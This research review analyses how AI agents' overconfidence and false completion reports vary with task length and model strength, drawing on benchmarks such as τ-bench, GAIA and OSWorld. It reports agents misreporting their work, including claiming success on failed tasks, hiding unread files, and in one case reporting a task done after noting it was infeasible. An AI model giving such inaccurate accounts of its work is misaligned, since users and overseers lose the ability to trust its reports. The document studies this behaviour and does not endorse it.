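Chen and colleagues report totals that allow a rough comparison of Claude Sonnet 4's false success under shorter and longer step limits, although they do not give the rate for each limit. The model falsely reported success in 650 of 1,000 episodes. Half the episodes tested a single skill and had limits of 5 to 20 steps. The model ended 203 of these 500 correctly, so at most 297 ended in false success. At least 353 of the false reports therefore came from the other 500 episodes, which combined several skills and had limits of 25 to 40 steps.

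The model thus falsely reported success in at most 59% of the short episodes and at least 71% of the long ones. But it completed only 8 of the 500 long episodes, so it had far more failures that it could report as successes. We can't tell from the totals whether a failed long episode was more likely to end in a false report than a failed short one. The longer tasks were also harder, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate, as in studies of stated confidence.

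The step limits are maximums, so they don't show how long the agent worked. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 6.8 steps per episode. An agent that falsely reports success early in a long task produces a short run. Researchers who sorted runs by steps taken would count that false report among the short runs and could conclude that false success becomes rarer as tasks get longer.

Chen and colleagues also tried telling agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. With this feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 worked longer, averaging 10.8 steps, and its rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points. Its rate of correctly completed and reported tasks rose by only 0.9 points, while the share of episodes that ran out of steps without a report rose by 8.5 points.

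### Measuring the effect of length on completion reports

Checking completion reports from long tasks can show that an agent sometimes claims work it has not done, which kinds of work it leaves out, and what the user fails to learn as a result. Showing that length caused the false claims also requires reports from comparable short tasks, because the agent might make false claims just as often after five minutes of work.

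Researchers could test the effect of task length directly by having agents review sets of 10, 50 and 250 files from the same collection, with the same average file size and kind of defect. They would run every agent on all three sizes and record how often it left files unread and, when it did, how often it disclosed this. If agents left files unread more often in larger sets but disclosed it at the same rate, longer reviews would produce more misleading reports only because more of them were incomplete. If agents also disclosed unread files at a lower rate, their reporting would be getting worse too.

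To measure overconfidence, the researchers would also need to ask the agent, just before its final report, for the probability that it had read every file. An agent that answers 95% after reading half the files is overconfident. If it answers 20% and then claims a complete review, the problem is in its reporting, and lowering its stated confidence further would not fix that.

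## Whether stronger models are less overconfident on long tasks

A stronger model can have a smaller overconfidence gap without judging itself any better, simply because it fails less often.

Suppose an older model succeeds on 40% of its runs and always estimates its chance of success at 0.9. The table compares it with three imaginary successors.

| Model | Success rate | Estimates | Gap | AUROC |
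|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 0.9 for every run | +0.50 | 0.5 |
| Successor A | 80% | 0.9 for every run | +0.10 | 0.5 |
| Successor B | 40% | 0.5 for every run | +0.10 | 0.5 |
| Successor C | 40% | 0.8 for successful runs, 0.3 for failed ones | +0.10 | 1.0 |

All three successors have the same gap. Successor A does better work, but its estimates are no more informative than before. Only B and C are better at assessing their own performance. Both estimate their average success rate more accurately, and C can also identify which runs a user should check.

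### How better performance moves the gap to longer tasks

A model that improves only as successor A does will be just as overconfident as before, but on longer tasks. Suppose the 50% time horizon grows from one hour to five, and both the old and the new model always state 90% confidence. The success rates below come from METR's curve, with an 80% horizon one fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

| Human time for the task | Old model's success | Old model's gap | New model's success | New model's gap |
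|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | +10 points | 94% | −4 points |
| 1 hour | 50% | +40 points | 80% | +10 points |
| 5 hours | 20% | +70 points | 50% | +40 points |
| 25 hours | 6% | +84 points | 20% | +70 points |

On a fixed set of one-hour tasks, overconfidence would fall from 40 points to 10 with the new model. But if a user also moved from one-hour to five-hour tasks, overconfidence would still be 40 points.

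The terminal tasks in *Blind Spots* show the same effect. On the easier set, GLM-5.2's average forecast was 6 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its overconfidence gap was 25 points smaller, entirely because it succeeded more often.

### Trends within the Claude, GPT and Llama families

Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four standard tests of coding, science and general knowledge. On the single-step Python problems, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose among the Claude models, but showed no trend among the Llama and GPT models.

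The more capable Claude models also tended to have a higher AUROC, so their improvement probably didn't come only from solving more problems. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

The contract experiment gives a cleaner comparison because every model had the same 50% chance of being able to solve each problem. More capable models tended to learn more from their earlier wins and losses, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract than at the first, mainly because they turned down more contracts. Their stated chances of success fell much less than their acceptance rates, and their AUROC rose only slightly, meaning they were hardly better at picking the problems they could solve.

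On the multi-step bug fixes, the only experiment in which the models could reason at length, the reasoning models (o1, GPT 5.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5) were as overconfident as the other models or more so, and they were no better at ranking their runs. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better, because training a model to reason might also teach it to notice and correct its mistakes. Models that fixed more bugs did not usually have a higher AUROC either.

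In the life-expectancy test, by contrast, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than other models did. But each question in that test needed one answer and stated how accurate it had to be, while a coding agent has to work out the difficulty from the code and a long record of its own actions.

### Two years of models on the same tasks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), part of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

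Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent deals with an airline customer and changes a booking database, and a run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors. They also used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. After each run, the agent saw its whole conversation again and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

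Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The next table takes exact figures for three models from the June 2026 versions of their pages on HAL's website: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. HAL's calibration score is 1 minus the ECE, so higher is better. The last column is the success rate plus the ECE, which is the highest average confidence the model could have had given those two figures.

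| Model | Released | Success rate | Calibration score | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.329 | 0.411 | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.728 | 0.567 | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.890 | 0.720 | 90.5% |

From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the calibration score rose by 0.56 and the success rate by 59 points. Rabanser and colleagues describe all the agents as severely overconfident on τ-bench. If nearly all the errors were overestimates, the three models' average confidence was close to the figures in the last column, and it stayed at roughly 90% over two years. In that case, the newer models were better calibrated because their success rates had risen closer to that level.

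Two pages from March 2026, when HAL covered 13 agents, fit the same pattern. The highest possible average was 89.4% in *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and 86.7% in *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, although GPT-5.2 succeeded 25 points more often.

Brier scores also suggest a small improvement in judgement. GPT-5.5 scored 0.156, slightly better than the 0.163 it would have got by stating its own success rate every time. The same strategy would have improved GPT-5.2's score from 0.305 to 0.239 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 0.620 to 0.163.

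The rise in AUROC is also encouraging, but GPT-5.5's failures amount to only about five of the 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula gives no credit for ties, so a model that often repeats the same estimate can score below 0.5 without ranking its runs backwards. In their plots, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 could raise their success rate on τ-bench by setting aside low-confidence runs, and only modestly.

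Errors in a benchmark can also make strong models look overconfident, because a wrong answer key most often penalises the agents that solve the most tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, calibration improved for almost every agent.

### Better calibration without better ranking

The GAIA results show the difference between calibration and discrimination more clearly. The averages below come from HAL's table of all 15 agents in *Benchmark: GAIA* (2026).

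| Agents | Average success rate | Average calibration score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with success below 50% | 30% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Seven with success above 50% | 67% | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The stronger agents had a much lower calibration error, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate agent (79.2% correct) had the lowest AUROC (0.57).

Expected calibration error (ECE) was 20 points lower in the stronger group than in the weaker one, while the success rate was 37 points higher. If all the agents had been overconfident and their stated confidence had been the same in both groups, ECE would have fallen by more than 20 points. The lower error is therefore not evidence that stronger agents stated lower confidence. However, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 15 models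 that was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

A strong agent can do well on both calibration and AUROC. One agent with a 68.5% success rate had a calibration score of 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.80, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and 0.76. But a user could not have predicted either result from the success rate, because the three agents that answered more questions correctly than these two had lower calibration scores, between 0.76 and 0.79.

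Lin and colleagues found a similar exception when they repeated their HotpotQA experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same questions, but its estimates were less accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.248 against 0.125.

This does not show that Gemini was twice as overconfident. Qwen's average gap was close to zero because its estimates were too low early in a run and too high later, and Gemini's larger error may also include both underestimates and overestimates. Gemini's late-step figure is based on only 13 checkpoints (estimates at individual steps). Even if they all came from different runs, the 95% margin of error on their success rate could be as large as 27 percentage points.

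### Completion claims from a stronger and a weaker agent

A stronger agent is more often correct when it reports that a task is complete, but its failures can be harder to notice. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) compared two agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

The stronger agent was a pipeline of three copies of qwen3.7-plus. The first copy checked whether the task was possible, the second made a plan, and the third carried it out. The weaker agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a single open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Both could take up to 100 steps per task.

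| Result | qwen3.7-plus pipeline | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 of 361 | 113 of 361 |
| Actions taken in total | 6,883 | 19,128 |
| Completion claims | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were correct | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Failures reported as done | 64 of 71 (90%) | 118 of 248 (48%) |
| False claims as a share of all runs | 18% | 33% |
| Declared failures | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent fails less often, so its user would receive about half as many false claims. But when it fails, it nearly always reports success, so the user gets less warning. In about 9,100 calls to the model, the copy that carries out the work never used its command for declaring failure.

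Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability improved the agent's work but stopped it from reporting trouble. Their figures are weaker evidence for the second claim than they first appear. Of UI-TARS's 361 runs, 214 ended with a claim of completion and the other 147 reached the 100-step limit. Its declared failures therefore probably came from runs that hit the limit, not from runs it stopped because it had detected a problem.

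At least 12 of the 142 declared failures came from runs that OSWorld counted as successes, because only 130 of the failed UI-TARS runs lacked a completion claim. OSWorld includes 27 impossible tasks, on which giving up is the right response.

The stronger agent's first stage refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks before any work began, and it never refused a possible one. The agent falsely claimed to have completed the other seven, and it never reported failure on any task it had started.

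The agent's written reasoning often contained signs of trouble that its final report left out. Kumar and colleagues searched the reasoning for phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles", and found at least one in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long on average, so the phrases had more chances to appear in them. In one failed run, however, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. This example suggests that some false reports come from how the agent ends a run rather than from a failure to notice the problem.

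The comparison cannot isolate the effect of model strength, because the software accounts for part of the difference in success. On OSWorld, qwen3.7-plus averaged 73.3 points in its maker's own software and 82.9 in the three-stage pipeline. The software may also affect how the agents report their results. Neither agent gave a probability of success, so their overconfidence gaps are unknown.

### Model strength and task length together

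Kumar and colleagues also sorted the stronger agent's claims by run length. The claims were right 88% of the time when made within ten steps and 41% of the time when made after fifty. On its longest runs, the stronger agent's claims were no more reliable than the weaker agent's claims overall.

Length itself may not cause that decline. The successful runs had a median of 10 steps and the failed runs had a median of 23, so sorting by steps largely separates successes from failures. Kumar and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for UI-TARS, so it is unclear whether its claims became unreliable sooner.

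GAIA comes closer to comparing both factors, because its three difficulty levels depend partly on how many steps a question requires. Questions at the first level take one or two steps, those at the second take three to five, and those at the third take six or more. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and discrimination were modestly worse at the harder levels, with large differences between models. They say that the Claude models' confidence stayed well aligned with their success even on more complex questions.

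The harder levels also require more tools and more complicated reasoning, and success falls from level to level, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. Six steps is very short compared with tasks that take a person hours, and the agents had only ten minutes per question.

*Blind Spots* compares models of different strength on two sets of terminal tasks that differ in difficulty and probably in length. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B on both sets, but its overconfidence increased almost as much as Qwen3.5-9B's on the harder set. Both increases were too small to attribute to length.

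None of these studies measures the confidence of strong and weak models on the same kind of work, using tasks with known human completion times. Most of the models are out of date. The newest in Barkan and colleagues' experiments are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 have since succeeded GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, HAL's newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026. In *CURA*'s comparison of published OSWorld scores, Claude Fable 5 reaches 86.0 in its maker's software, well above qwen3.7-plus.

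Newer models still misreport their work, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-terra did in the OverclaimBench file reviews. But those runs did not include estimates of success, so they cannot show whether the newest models are less overconfident on long tasks.

Researchers could test this by comparing models at task lengths where they succeed equally often. In the earlier example, the old model succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks and the new model on half of the five-hour tasks. If the new model's estimates still average 90% on the five-hour tasks and its AUROC is no higher, then it can do longer work but is just as overconfident at the limit of its ability. If its average is closer to 50% or its AUROC is higher, it judges itself better, and a higher success rate can't be the reason because both models succeed half the time.
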